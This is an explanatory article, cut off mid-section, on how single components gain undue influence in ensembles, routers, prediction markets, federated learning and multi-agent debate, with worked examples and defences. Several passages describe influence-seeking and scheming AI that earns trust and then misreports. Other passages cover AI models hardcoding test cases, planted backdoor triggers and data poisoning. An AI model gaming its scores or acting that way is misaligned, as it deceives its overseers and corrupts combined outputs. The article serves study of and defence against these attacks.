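# How one component can gain undue influence in ensembles, routers, prediction markets and multi-agent debate

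## What is an aggregation mechanism, and what counts as gaming one?

An aggregation mechanism is a rule that turns the outputs of several components into one output, choice or price. A component is any part whose output the rule combines with others: a statistical learner, an expert network inside a larger model, a whole language model, an agent (a language model that acts over several steps), a human forecaster or a trader. People combine components because different components make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. The rule also determines how much each component counts, which gives a component, or whoever owns it, a reason to care about the rule. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a polling site that rated pollsters largely on past performance and used those ratings to weight their polls in its averages.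 The ratings were public, and a low one could lose a pollster business. A pollster therefore had two aims, to measure opinion well and to be rated highly, and these may conflict.

### Four kinds of mechanism

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained learners. Each learner submits a label ("spam") or a number (a 70 per cent chance of rain), and the rule takes a vote or an average. A weight is the number by which the mechanism multiplies a component's output or vote. A boosting algorithm trains learners one after another, focuses each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and gives larger weights to learners with fewer errors. Pools of forecasters work similarly. The simplest is the linear pool, a weighted average of probabilities, which the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back to at least 1961. Logarithmic pooling, the best-known alternative, takes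 a weighted geometric mean and rescales it so the probabilities sum to one.

A router decides which expert, model or agent handles an input. One kind sits inside a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network in which a learned router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many expert subnetworks. In the standard design, which *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) sets out, the router computes a score for every expert from the token, converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and keeps the K largest. Each chosen expert submits a vector of numbers, and the layer returns their weighted sum:

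h = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the token x, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the top K. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with 64 experts and two active, so the other 62 have no effect on that token. Other routers choose among complete models or agents, which may also submit information about themselves, such as a description of their skills.

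In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders submit orders backed by money, and the market produces a price, so that 63 cents is read as a 63 per cent chance. Settlement establishes the official outcome and pays the traders. Theorists often study a variant, Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, in which traders state probabilities in turn and each receives the score of its own forecast minus the score of the previous one. A trader then profits only by improving on the previous forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on eliciting and combining beliefs, points out that most markets in practice work differently. In either design, no one assigns weights to traders. How far a trader can move the price depends on its money and on how readily others trade against it.

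In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote or judgment. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li et al., 2023), several copies of a model first solve a problem separately. Each copy then receives the others' replies in its prompt, with a request for an updated answer, and this step repeats for further rounds. Each agent submits text, usually an answer with its reasoning. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalizes debate as ending with a set of last-round replies, so another rule, such as a majority vote, has to pick among them. Some systems use a combining model for this, a language model that reads other models' answers and writes or chooses the final one. The "representative agent" in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective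 Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) is a combining model that consults a network of peers and then decides alone.

### Influence and weight

Influence is how much the combined output changes when one component changes its own output. Suppose forecasters A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and put the chance of rain at 60, 70 and 40 per cent. A linear pool returns

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59

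If A goes up by 20 points, to 80 per cent, the pool goes up by 10 points, to 0.69. The same increase by C raises the pool by only 4 points, to 0.63. In a linear pool, a component's influence per point is its weight. The weight also limits how far a component can move the pool. If C reports zero, the pool still stands at 0.51.

In a vote, by contrast, influence can differ from weight. Suppose the same three forecasters vote on a rain warning that needs more than half of the total weight. A has exactly half, and B and C share the other half unequally, so a warning needs A and at least one of the others. B and C therefore have equal influence despite their different weights. Each changes the result only when A votes yes and the other votes no, which is one of the four ways those two can vote. A changes the result in three of the four ways B and C can vote. In debate, the gap between weight and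 influence can be even wider, because an agent with one vote among many may persuade the others to change theirs, and the definition counts that effect too.

Weights seldom stay fixed. Multiplicative weights algorithms update them by multiplying each forecaster's weight by a factor that depends on its latest error. In the common form that Roughgarden and Schrijvers analyse, the factor is 1 − η × loss, where the loss measures the error and η, the learning rate, controls how much a given loss lowers the factor. With η at 0.4 and the squared error as the loss, if it rains, A, B and C have losses of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.36. After rescaling to sum to one, their weights become 0.504, 0.312 and 0.184. B gains the most because its forecast of 70 per cent was the closest.

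The usual measure of such an algorithm is regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. If the pool's losses over a season add up to 22 and the best forecaster's to 18, the regret is 4. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Because regret is a total, a season with low regret can still include a day on which a single forecaster made the pool's forecast much worse. Regret can also be misleading when forecasters have interests of their own. The algorithm receives only their reports, which may differ from their beliefs, so it can have low regret relative to those reports and still do badly given what the forecasters knew.

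### Deserved influence and gaming

Some components ought to count for more. For a yes-or-no question there is even an exact answer to how much more, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, take from earlier work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. If the voters err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and voter i is right with known probability pᵢ, then the weights that make the fewest errors are

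wᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 per cent of the time, and a voter who flips a coin should get none. Large influence is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself.

Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, the analysts have separately examined the firm's accounts, bank payments and suppliers. In the other, all three have worked from the same credit-rating report. The votes look alike, but the second group has roughly one analyst's worth of evidence. Under Bara's formal test, a new report Z should not change the result if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, meaning that Z adds no information about the true state Θ once the existing reports R are known. The influence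 a component deserves therefore depends on both its own accuracy and what the other components have already supplied.

Gaming an aggregation mechanism means gaining influence by exploiting its rule rather than by contributing better information. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) make the same distinction in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* for people who adapt to an automated decision. Improvement changes both the prediction and the thing predicted, while gaming changes only the prediction. Their example is a job applicant who contributes to open-source software because a hiring program rewards it. If contributing makes the applicant a better engineer, that is improvement. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the applicant has only raised a score. The act is the same in both cases, so an observer needs to know whether contributing improves engineering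 skill to tell them apart. Similarly, a forecaster may gain weight by buying better instruments or by learning which reports the formula favours, and the weights alone won't show which happened.

Undue influence can also arise by accident, without any gaming. For example, a forecaster whose method has stopped working keeps its old weight for a while.

### Four routes to undue influence

A component can gain undue influence by misreporting, by earning trust and then misusing it, by adding copies of itself, or by altering the score or the official outcome.

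Misreporting means submitting something other than one's real belief. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, already worried about weather forecasters "playing the system" by choosing forecasts to suit the scoring rather than the weather they expected. A badly chosen scoring rule encourages this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a natural-looking rule that pays a forecaster who reports probability p of rain p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60 per cent expects 0.52 from an honest report and 0.60 from reporting that rain is certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

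The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true belief. Brier's own proposal, the quadratic score, is the standard example. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use for a yes-or-no event, it is a penalty of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster whose true belief is q expects to pay

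q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared difference is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening should expect an average penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60 per cent and 0.40 for reporting 100 per cent.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible when its design makes truthful reporting a component's best strategy. Whether it does depends on the component's goal. The quadratic score gives a forecaster who wants a good score, or the weight that a good score earns, a strong reason to report honestly. It does much less to deter misreporting by a forecaster whose owner sells umbrellas and wants today's pooled forecast of rain to be high.

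Someone with such an aim may do better to wait. A component can report accurately for months, gain weight, and then report falsely on the one occasion that matters. Under the multiplicative rule above, with losses between 0 and 1, a single false report removes at most a fraction η of the forecaster's weight before rescaling, however much harm it does. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes this pattern for AI systems in general, where those that seek influence would at first gain it mostly by being useful and looking harmless. Until the component reports falsely, its influence is deserved by any test based only on its record.

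A component can gain influence under any rule that counts participants by entering copies of itself. If A, B and C have equal weights, their average is about 0.57, and C's share of it is one third. If C also enters the same forecast under two more names, the average falls to 0.50 and C's share rises to three fifths. Computer scientists call the creation of false identities a Sybil attack. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) analyses how a player in a weighted vote may gain by splitting its weight among several names, even though its total weight stays the same. Bara stresses that the same distortion can arise without an attacker, when a system sends one document to several agents and then counts their reports as separate evidence.

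The remaining way to game a mechanism is to change the outcome it scores forecasts against. If C had been able to keep the official rain gauge dry, A and B would have lost weight even though their forecasts were right. In a prediction market, a trader could bring about the event or influence the source or people that decide the settlement. A software example is "hardcoding" test cases, which means writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI models routinely do this. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this kind of gaming, because it takes the outcome as given.

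### Three senses of "seeking" influence

When we say a component seeks influence, we may mean that its owner or an attacker is using it to gain influence. For example, a trader may place orders to move a price, a company may tune its model to win work from a router, or an intruder may plant a hostile agent in a group. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) studies the last case. The component itself doesn't need an aim, so it can be as simple as a fixed list of false answers.

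A component can also gain influence through selection. A multiplicative-weights algorithm increases the share of any forecaster with small losses, whatever the reason for them. If a forecaster has a quirk that happens to score well, the quirk will have more effect on the combined output, and an observer may describe the forecaster as seeking influence even though it has no aim.

Or the component may itself pursue a goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay about which motives AI training is likely to produce, describes two such cases. "Fitness-seekers" want influence after training, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. "Schemers" want influence because it gives them power to pursue some other long-term goal. The essay contrasts both with "kludges", bundles of narrower aims that training favoured because they scored well. All three can behave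 identically in training, so good scores can't distinguish them, but they may act very differently once the system is in use. How often training produces a system that seeks influence is an open question. Christiano thinks it very plausible that this would happen by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

Most of the evidence concerns components that an owner or attacker directs, partly because these cases are easier to study. An experimenter can tell one agent to push a wrong answer and count how often the group follows, and an investigator can trace a trader's orders. Showing that a component has its own goal is much harder, because researchers have to infer the goal from behaviour that selection alone might also explain.

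## How far can one member move an average, a vote or a boosted ensemble?

Some combining rules stay the same however their members behave. A plain average, for example, always gives every member equal weight. The harm one bad member can do under such a rule can be calculated, and it depends largely on whether the rule limits what a member can submit.

### Averages

Suppose four of the five thermometers in a room read 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees. If the fifth reads 22, the average is 20. If it reads 422, the average is 100, and whoever controls it can produce any average by choosing its reading. Averaging probabilities is safer because each one must be between zero and one, so a forecaster's weight limits how far it can move a linear pool.

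Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single input can move any weighted sum of unbounded inputs arbitrarily far. They studied distributed training, in which a central server holds a model and many machines, called workers, each compute a gradient from some of the data. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. The server combines the gradients and updates the model. In federated learning, a common version, the workers might be phones or hospitals that keep their data private, so the server can't check how a worker arrived at its gradient. A worker is "Byzantine" if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

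Let the server's rule be F = Σ λᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the vector from worker i and the weights λᵢ are not zero. If the last worker wants the output to be some vector U, it can solve for the vector it needs to send:

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

Giving a bad worker a small weight doesn't stop it from controlling the average, because a worker with a weight of one thousandth can send a vector a thousand times as long. A weight of zero would stop it, but assigning that weight requires knowing which worker is bad. The argument assumes that the bad worker can see what the others sent and that the server accepts vectors of any length. If the server shortens long vectors to a fixed maximum length before averaging, one worker among a thousand can move the result only slightly.

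### Medians, trimmed means and Krum

The median of the five thermometers is 20 when the fifth reads 422, and 19 when it reads minus 1,000. The bad thermometer can move the median only between those two values. If f of n numbers are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones as long as n is greater than 2f.

A trimmed mean drops the β highest and β lowest values and averages the rest. If β is 1 and one reading is 422, it returns the average of 19, 20 and 21. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) requires β to be at least the number of bad workers and less than half of all workers for the trimmed mean's guarantee to hold. Whoever sets β therefore needs an upper limit on the number of bad workers in advance, which the median doesn't require.

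*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derived error bounds for the trimmed mean and the median. With m machines, n data points on each and a fraction α of the machines bad, the trimmed mean has an error of order α/√n + 1/√(nm), which is the best possible order. Adding machines shrinks only the second term. The median has an extra error term of order 1/n, but it needs weaker assumptions about the data.

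On gradients, both rules treat each parameter separately, and small errors add up over many parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares them with the best achievable rule under mild assumptions about the noise. Their error can be √d times as large, where d is the number of parameters, or a thousand times as large for a model with a million parameters.

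Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one worker's whole vector instead. With n workers, up to f of them bad, it scores each vector by its total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the vector with the lowest score. Using the distance to all the other vectors would tolerate one bad worker but not two who collude, because one could send a remote vector that drags the centre of the group away while the other sends a vector at the new centre, which would then be picked. Krum needs 2f + 2 < n, so a server with 100 workers can tolerate up to 48 bad ones, provided the honest gradients aren't too noisy. The chosen vector may still come from a bad worker, but only if it lies close to honest vectors.

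*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) showed that Krum can fail when corruption hits different parameters in different workers. Every vector may then contain a few bad numbers, so any rule that returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, returns bad numbers too. The parameter-by-parameter median still works as long as fewer than half of the numbers for each parameter are bad.

Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the variance of the honest vectors, and judge the rule by its worst case. With n workers, f of them bad, no rule can have a worst case below f/(n − 2f), and the worst case is unbounded unless n is greater than 2f. With 100 workers,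 the minimum is 0.125 if 10 are bad, 2 if 40 are bad and 24.5 if 49 are bad. For 10 bad workers, their bounds put MultiKrum's worst case between 0.5 and 2.6 in its best setting, and Krum's between 1.2 and 6.6.

One of their constructions shows how bad workers can do damage even under a rule with a proven guarantee. Suppose two of ten workers are bad, each worker sends one number, and MultiKrum averages the eight numbers with the lowest scores. Two workers send −1, six send 0 and two send 0.99. The rule drops the −1s, which are slightly farther from the rest, and returns about 0.25. If the workers who sent 0.99 are the bad ones, the rule has discarded two honest workers and kept both bad ones, whose numbers didn't look extreme. The average of the honest workers' numbers is −0.25.

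Robust aggregation also used to be slow, since Krum compares every pair of workers. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input. In experiments, the rule neutralized many known poisoning attacks and caused little loss of accuracy when there was no attack.

The limit of one half still applies. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends it to networks without a central server, where agents exchange models only with their neighbours. In these networks, the limit applies to the inputs each agent receives, so an attacker who controls few agents overall could still control most of one target's neighbours.

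### The veto in a logarithmic pool

Probabilities have a floor and a ceiling, but a rule can undo the protection this gives. For a yes-or-no event, a logarithmic pool averages log odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* sets out:

ln( x* / (1 − x*) ) = Σ wᵢ ln( xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ) )

Here xᵢ is member i's probability, wᵢ its weight and x* the pooled probability. As xᵢ goes to zero, its log odds go to minus infinity. So if one member reports zero, the pooled probability is zero for any positive weight, however small, unless another member with positive weight reports one. In that case the formula is undefined.

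Reports close to zero also have a large effect on a logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two equally weighted forecasts of 0.1 and 50 per cent, which pool to about 3 per cent. A linear pool would return about 25 per cent. If nine of ten equally weighted forecasters put the chance of an event at 90 per cent and the tenth reports one in a million, the logarithmic pool returns about 65 per cent, or about 31 per cent if the tenth reports one in a trillion. The linear pool returns 81 per cent in both cases.

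The veto follows from what log odds measure, which is the strength of evidence. A report of zero amounts to a claim of infinitely strong evidence. If the tenth forecaster has seen proof that the event can't happen, the pool should go to zero, but it goes to zero even if the forecaster has no proof. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the case by assuming that every member gives every outcome a positive probability. A designer can enforce something similar with a floor that treats any report below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. The tenth forecaster can then bring the result down only to 82 per cent, but the pool can no longer make full use of a member who knows the event can't happen.

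### Is trimming the best available rule?

Sports competitions often drop the highest and lowest scores in case somebody has bribed a judge. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) asked whether any rule could do better. In their model, n experts answer a yes-or-no question, and k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and can coordinate. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The designer picks a rule and then faces the worst combination of correlations and adversaries. Guo and Kong measure regret against an ideal aggregator that knows the correlations and receives only the honest reports, rather than against the best single forecaster.

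When the loss is the absolute error, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops the k lowest and k highest reports. If x experts out of n answer yes, it returns

(x − k) / (n − 2k)

with 0 and 1 as the limits. With 100 experts, 10 adversaries and 70 yes answers, that is 60/80, or 0.75.

The result holds only while the share of adversaries, γ, is below a threshold that depends on how accurate the honest experts are. Suppose yes and no are equally likely and an honest expert is right 80 per cent of the time. Guo and Kong's formula for the regret is then 0.2(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ), which gives 0.2 with no adversaries, 0.225 when they make up a tenth of the experts, and 0.27 when they make up a fifth. At 37.5 per cent, the regret reaches 0.5, the same as always answering yes. Beyond that point, the best rule ignores the experts. The practical limit can therefore be well below one half, and adding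 experts doesn't help if the share of adversaries stays the same.

The designer also has to know k. If the designer guesses it wrong, the regret grows roughly in proportion to the mistake. Under squared error, the designer must know the experts' accuracy and how common a yes is as well. The best rule is again a sloping line with flat ends, but its position depends on those two numbers. Without them, no rule beats answering 50 per cent every time.

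Guo and Kong also tried their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The task was to decide whether an image belonged to one particular class, such as cats. They added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. A randomized version of the trimmed mean and a simple majority vote both got about 96 per cent right, compared with 98 per cent for one model trained on all the images. Plain averaging got much worse as they added more adversaries. But against a few adversaries that answered at random, averaging did slightly better than the robust rule, because the robust rule was too cautious.

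The assumption that experts are equally accurate matters a great deal. When Guo and Kong allowed a wider range of information and reports, a small group of adversaries could attack the pool effectively. This makes sense because one expert may then know something that nobody else does, and if the rule gives that expert substantial influence, an impostor can gain the same influence.

### Copies

All these limits depend on the number of members, so anyone who can add members can get past them. If the thermometer reading of 422 appears twice, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end returns 120.5. If it appears five times alongside the four correct readings, the median is 422.

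Copies can also matter when they are candidates rather than voters. Under a Borda count, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so adding weak copies of a rival can raise a candidate's score. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if such copies can't change which group of near-identical candidates wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that AI models and their answers are easy to copy with small changes. It adds that the standard way of training models on human preferences implicitly uses a Borda count, which is not independent of clones.

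Merging exact duplicates is simple, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows how to do it as a preparatory step. But the paper calls the resulting guarantee very weak, because replacing one adjective with a synonym is enough to stop a copy from counting as a duplicate. A more useful rule must also share weight among members that are similar but not identical. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) does this for combining AI benchmarks, and shows that an earlier scheme could give two almost identical items entirely different weights. The paper's own scheme does not treat all members equally. Few people mind this when the members are benchmark tasks, but human voters or paying participants might.

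Similarity weighting can also penalize members for being right. Good forecasters who work independently will often agree, and their outputs then look like copies. Bara's test for new information would separate the two cases, but it requires knowing where each report came from, which the outputs don't show.

Another option is to allow one vote per verified person or company. This keeps the weights equal, but someone has to verify identities, anonymous participants are excluded, and two real people can still submit the same model. A third option is to weight votes by money at risk, so that splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts gives no more weight than keeping them in one. Some blockchain systems use a stake-weighted median for this reason.

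### Numerai

Numerai, a hedge fund, weights predictions by the money staked on them. Outside data scientists submit the predictions, and the fund trades on a combination that it calls the Meta Model. According to Numerai's *Staking*, a guide to its current rules, a participant can "stake" a model by locking up NMR, the company's cryptographic token. Numerai pays more tokens for a good score and destroys some of the stake for a bad one. A model with no stake has zero weight in the Stake-Weighted Meta Model, however well it scores.

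The founders' reasoning appears in Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017), in *Numeraire*. Competitors who see their scores on the same test data again and again can tune a model to that data, and it then does badly on new data. They know better than the fund does whether they have done this. In the original design, a participant named a confidence c, the number of tokens they would risk to win one dollar. If a dollar buys e tokens and the model has a chance p of performing well, the bet pays on average only if

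p ≥ c / (c + e)

If one token is worth one dollar, someone who risks four tokens per dollar of prize money needs a model that succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Numerai has since replaced the auction with payouts that depend on the score, but participants still risk money to signal confidence.

One participant in the tournament also used several accounts. Numerai used to pay a bonus to models high on its leaderboard. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes three accounts that each began staking exactly 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round, so ordinary gains and losses would cancel while the stakes were equal. But because the three models were very different, there was a good chance that one would climb the leaderboard and collect the bonus. One did, and stayed at the top for about two months while the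 other two ranked outside the top 300. In less than six months, the combined 120 NMR grew to 222, of which 167 belonged to the leading account.

Numerai first announced that it would ban the accounts and reverse the payouts. It then changed its mind, let the user keep the tokens and barred the accounts only from the leaderboard and its bonus. It reasoned that someone who wanted zero risk would have kept evening out the three stakes. This user hadn't, which suggested real belief in the leading model. Numerai also concluded that it was responsible for building a payout system without loopholes, and went ahead with removing the bonus. The loophole was real, but the user's intent remains unclear. The post reports the gain in tokens but not any effect on the fund's predictions. Where stakes set the weights, however, a user can later stake tokens won this way to gain influence.

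Numerai also addresses copying through its scoring. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* describes a score that removes the part of a submission that is correlated with the Meta Model and measures how well the remainder matches the real outcome. An exact copy of the Meta Model has no remainder and scores zero. For rounds from November 6, 2026, the payout formula multiplies a contribution score of this kind by 32 and a plain accuracy score by 8. This reduces the reward for copying the consensus, but a participant can still put a large stake on a copy, at the risk of losing some of it.

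### AdaBoost

Numerai's weights come from money, while a boosting algorithm's come from measured error. AdaBoost, the classic example, combines many "weak" learners, each of which need only do somewhat better than a coin flip at sorting examples into two classes, +1 and −1. Carnegie Mellon's *Boosting*, a set of lecture notes, gives the steps:

1. Give each of the n training examples the same importance, 1/n.
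2. Find the learner with the smallest error ε, counting each mistake by the importance of the example.
3. Give that learner the weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the importance of each example by e^α if the learner got it wrong and by e^−α if it got it right, then rescale so that the total is one.
5. Repeat from step 2 for T rounds, then classify new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum of all the learners' votes.

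After the rescaling in step 4, the examples that the latest learner got wrong make up exactly half of the total importance. If a learner gets 1 per cent of the examples wrong, those examples count for half of the next learner's score.

The weight in step 3 is half the log-odds weight that Nitzan and Paroush derived for independent voters. A learner with an error of 0.01 gets a weight of ½ ln 99, or 2.30, and one with an error of 0.30 gets ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.42. Five of the weaker learners have a combined weight of 2.12, so the stronger one outvotes them even if they all disagree with it, but six would outvote it. The weight has no upper limit. It is 4.61 for an error of 0.0001 and would be infinite for an error of zero.

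If every learner in AdaBoost has an error of at most ½ − γ, the final vote after T rounds gets at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong. For learners with errors of 0.30, γ is 0.2, and the bound after 100 rounds is about 0.0003. The proof multiplies together one factor per round, 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is below one whenever the learner's error ε is below a half. The proof uses nothing else about the learner, so the bound holds whether it is a decision tree, a neural network or a program from an unknown source.

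That generality also lets a sabotaged learner gain a large weight. Suppose a supplier provides a learner that is right on 99 per cent of the training examples but returns +1 whenever an input contains a rare pattern, or trigger, that never appears in the training data. AdaBoost tests only the learner's training error, which is 0.01, and so gives it a weight of 2.30. On an input with the trigger, five learners with weights of 0.42 can all vote −1 and the ensemble will still return +1, because their weights total only 2.10. The lecture notes also bound the error on new examples, but that bound doesn't cover inputs with a planted trigger because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

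The simplest defence is to cap the weights. With a cap of 1, three of the weaker learners are enough to outvote the strong one. If the strong learner's low error is genuine, the cap discards some of the ensemble's best evidence. A cap makes most sense when somebody else supplies the learners, or when one learner's error looks too low for the difficulty of the task.

### When the first tree dominates

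A member can dominate an ensemble without having been planted there. Gradient boosting trains decision trees one after another, each to correct the error left by the earlier trees. In *DART*, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) measured the average contribution of each tree in a model that predicted a quantity from CT scans. The hundredth tree's contribution was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first's. The usual remedy, which multiplies each new tree's output by a constant such as 0.1, narrowed the gap to about 4 orders of magnitude.

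The order of training causes this, without anyone gaming the ensemble. The first tree learns the overall level of the answer, and the later trees learn deviations from it. If someone added 1,000 to every label in the training data, only the first tree would change. The ensemble therefore becomes very sensitive to the first tree's errors, while each later tree affects only a few cases.

DART, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach's remedy, borrows the idea of dropout from neural networks. Before training each new tree, it temporarily removes a random set of k existing trees, so the new tree is trained to compensate for them. Because the new tree and the removed ones then correct the same errors, DART multiplies the new tree by 1/(k + 1) and each removed tree by k/(k + 1) before putting the removed trees back. If it removed one tree, both are multiplied by 1/2. With DART, contributions stayed nearly equal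 across the ensemble. With 1,000 trees, the squared error on the CT task fell from 29.28 to 27.98, and a ranking score on web-search data rose from 46.31 to 46.70.

These tests measured accuracy on ordinary data, not resistance to attack. Dropout makes an ensemble less dependent on any single tree, which should help against one bad tree. It is unlikely to help if the training data is bad, because every new tree can then learn the same errors.

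### Poisoned ensembles

Recent experiments mostly concern bad training data. An attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and labels them with the answer it wants, so the ensemble learns to give that answer when it sees the trigger. *CatBack* (2025) tested this on XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, more than 90 per cent of inputs with the trigger got the attacker's answer in most cases, while accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), random forests classifying images of handwritten digits gave the attacker's answer for 100 per cent of inputs with the trigger at all three levels of poisoning tested.

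The random forest result shows that poisoned data can compromise an ensemble with no dominant member. The trees vote with equal weight, and each trains on its own random sample. But all the samples come from the same data, so most trees see some poisoned examples and learn the trigger. Capping weights or taking a median would not help here, because most of the trees are already compromised.

The standard way to catch a bad learner is to test it on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training. This catches crude poisoning, such as random wrong labels, which visibly lowers accuracy, but it misses backdoors unless the held-out examples contain their triggers. In the same study of random forests and other classifiers, backdoor poisoning changed clean accuracy on the digits by at most 1.15 percentage points. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves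 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give certain kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

Competitors can also game held-out scores if they can query them repeatedly. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill describes inferring the hidden answers from the scores and reaching fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest without downloading the training data. Organizers can reveal less about each score or, like Numerai, score predictions on events that haven't happened yet.

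A more promising defence trains each learner on a separate part of the data, so that one poisoned example can reach only one learner. *Soft Specialists* (2026) identifies this as the principle behind many existing defences. Suppose 50 learners vote 35 to 15. Nine changed votes would leave the result at 26 to 24, so nine poisoned examples can't overturn it, whatever they contain. This count assumes that a single bad example is always enough to flip its learner. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation based on the networks' inner workings, for attackers who can change only labels.

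The drawback is that each model has little data to learn from. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses random samples instead of separate parts, and its main experiments on handwritten digits train 10,000 models on 100 examples each. The samples come from 60,000 images, so any one poisoned image reaches about 17 of the 10,000 models.

A defender who finds the poisoned examples may be able to remove their effect without retraining the model from scratch. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) added poisoned data to a clean boosted model, which raised the attack's success rate to 100 per cent. It then removed the same data from the trees, and the success rate fell back to the clean model's level.

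## Can a forecaster gain weight by misreporting its beliefs?

AdaBoost sets each learner's weight once, but a multiplicative weights algorithm changes its forecasters' weights after every outcome. A forecaster who wants more weight therefore has a reason to consider how its report will affect the update, as well as how likely the event is. Roughgarden and Schrijvers modeled this. In each round, every forecaster forms a private belief b, the probability it gives to some event, and submits a report p, which may differ from b. The outcome r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then multiplies the forecaster's weight by f(p, r), which depends only on the report and the outcome. The forecaster knows f and chooses the report that maximizes its expected weight in the next round.

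Forecasters in this model want only to gain weight, unlike an attacker who wants the combined forecast to be wrong. Real forecasters misreport when they are rewarded for something other than accuracy. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who serve the public and may report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent, because people dislike unexpected rain.

### Absolute loss rewards rounding

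Suppose the factor is 1 − η|p − r|, so that a forecaster loses weight in proportion to the distance between its report and the outcome. This distance is the absolute loss, and FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings relied mainly on it in 2017. It rewards exaggeration for the same reason as the first section's rule of paying p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief b expects a loss of

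b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

which is lowest at p = 0 if b is below a half and at p = 1 if b is above a half.

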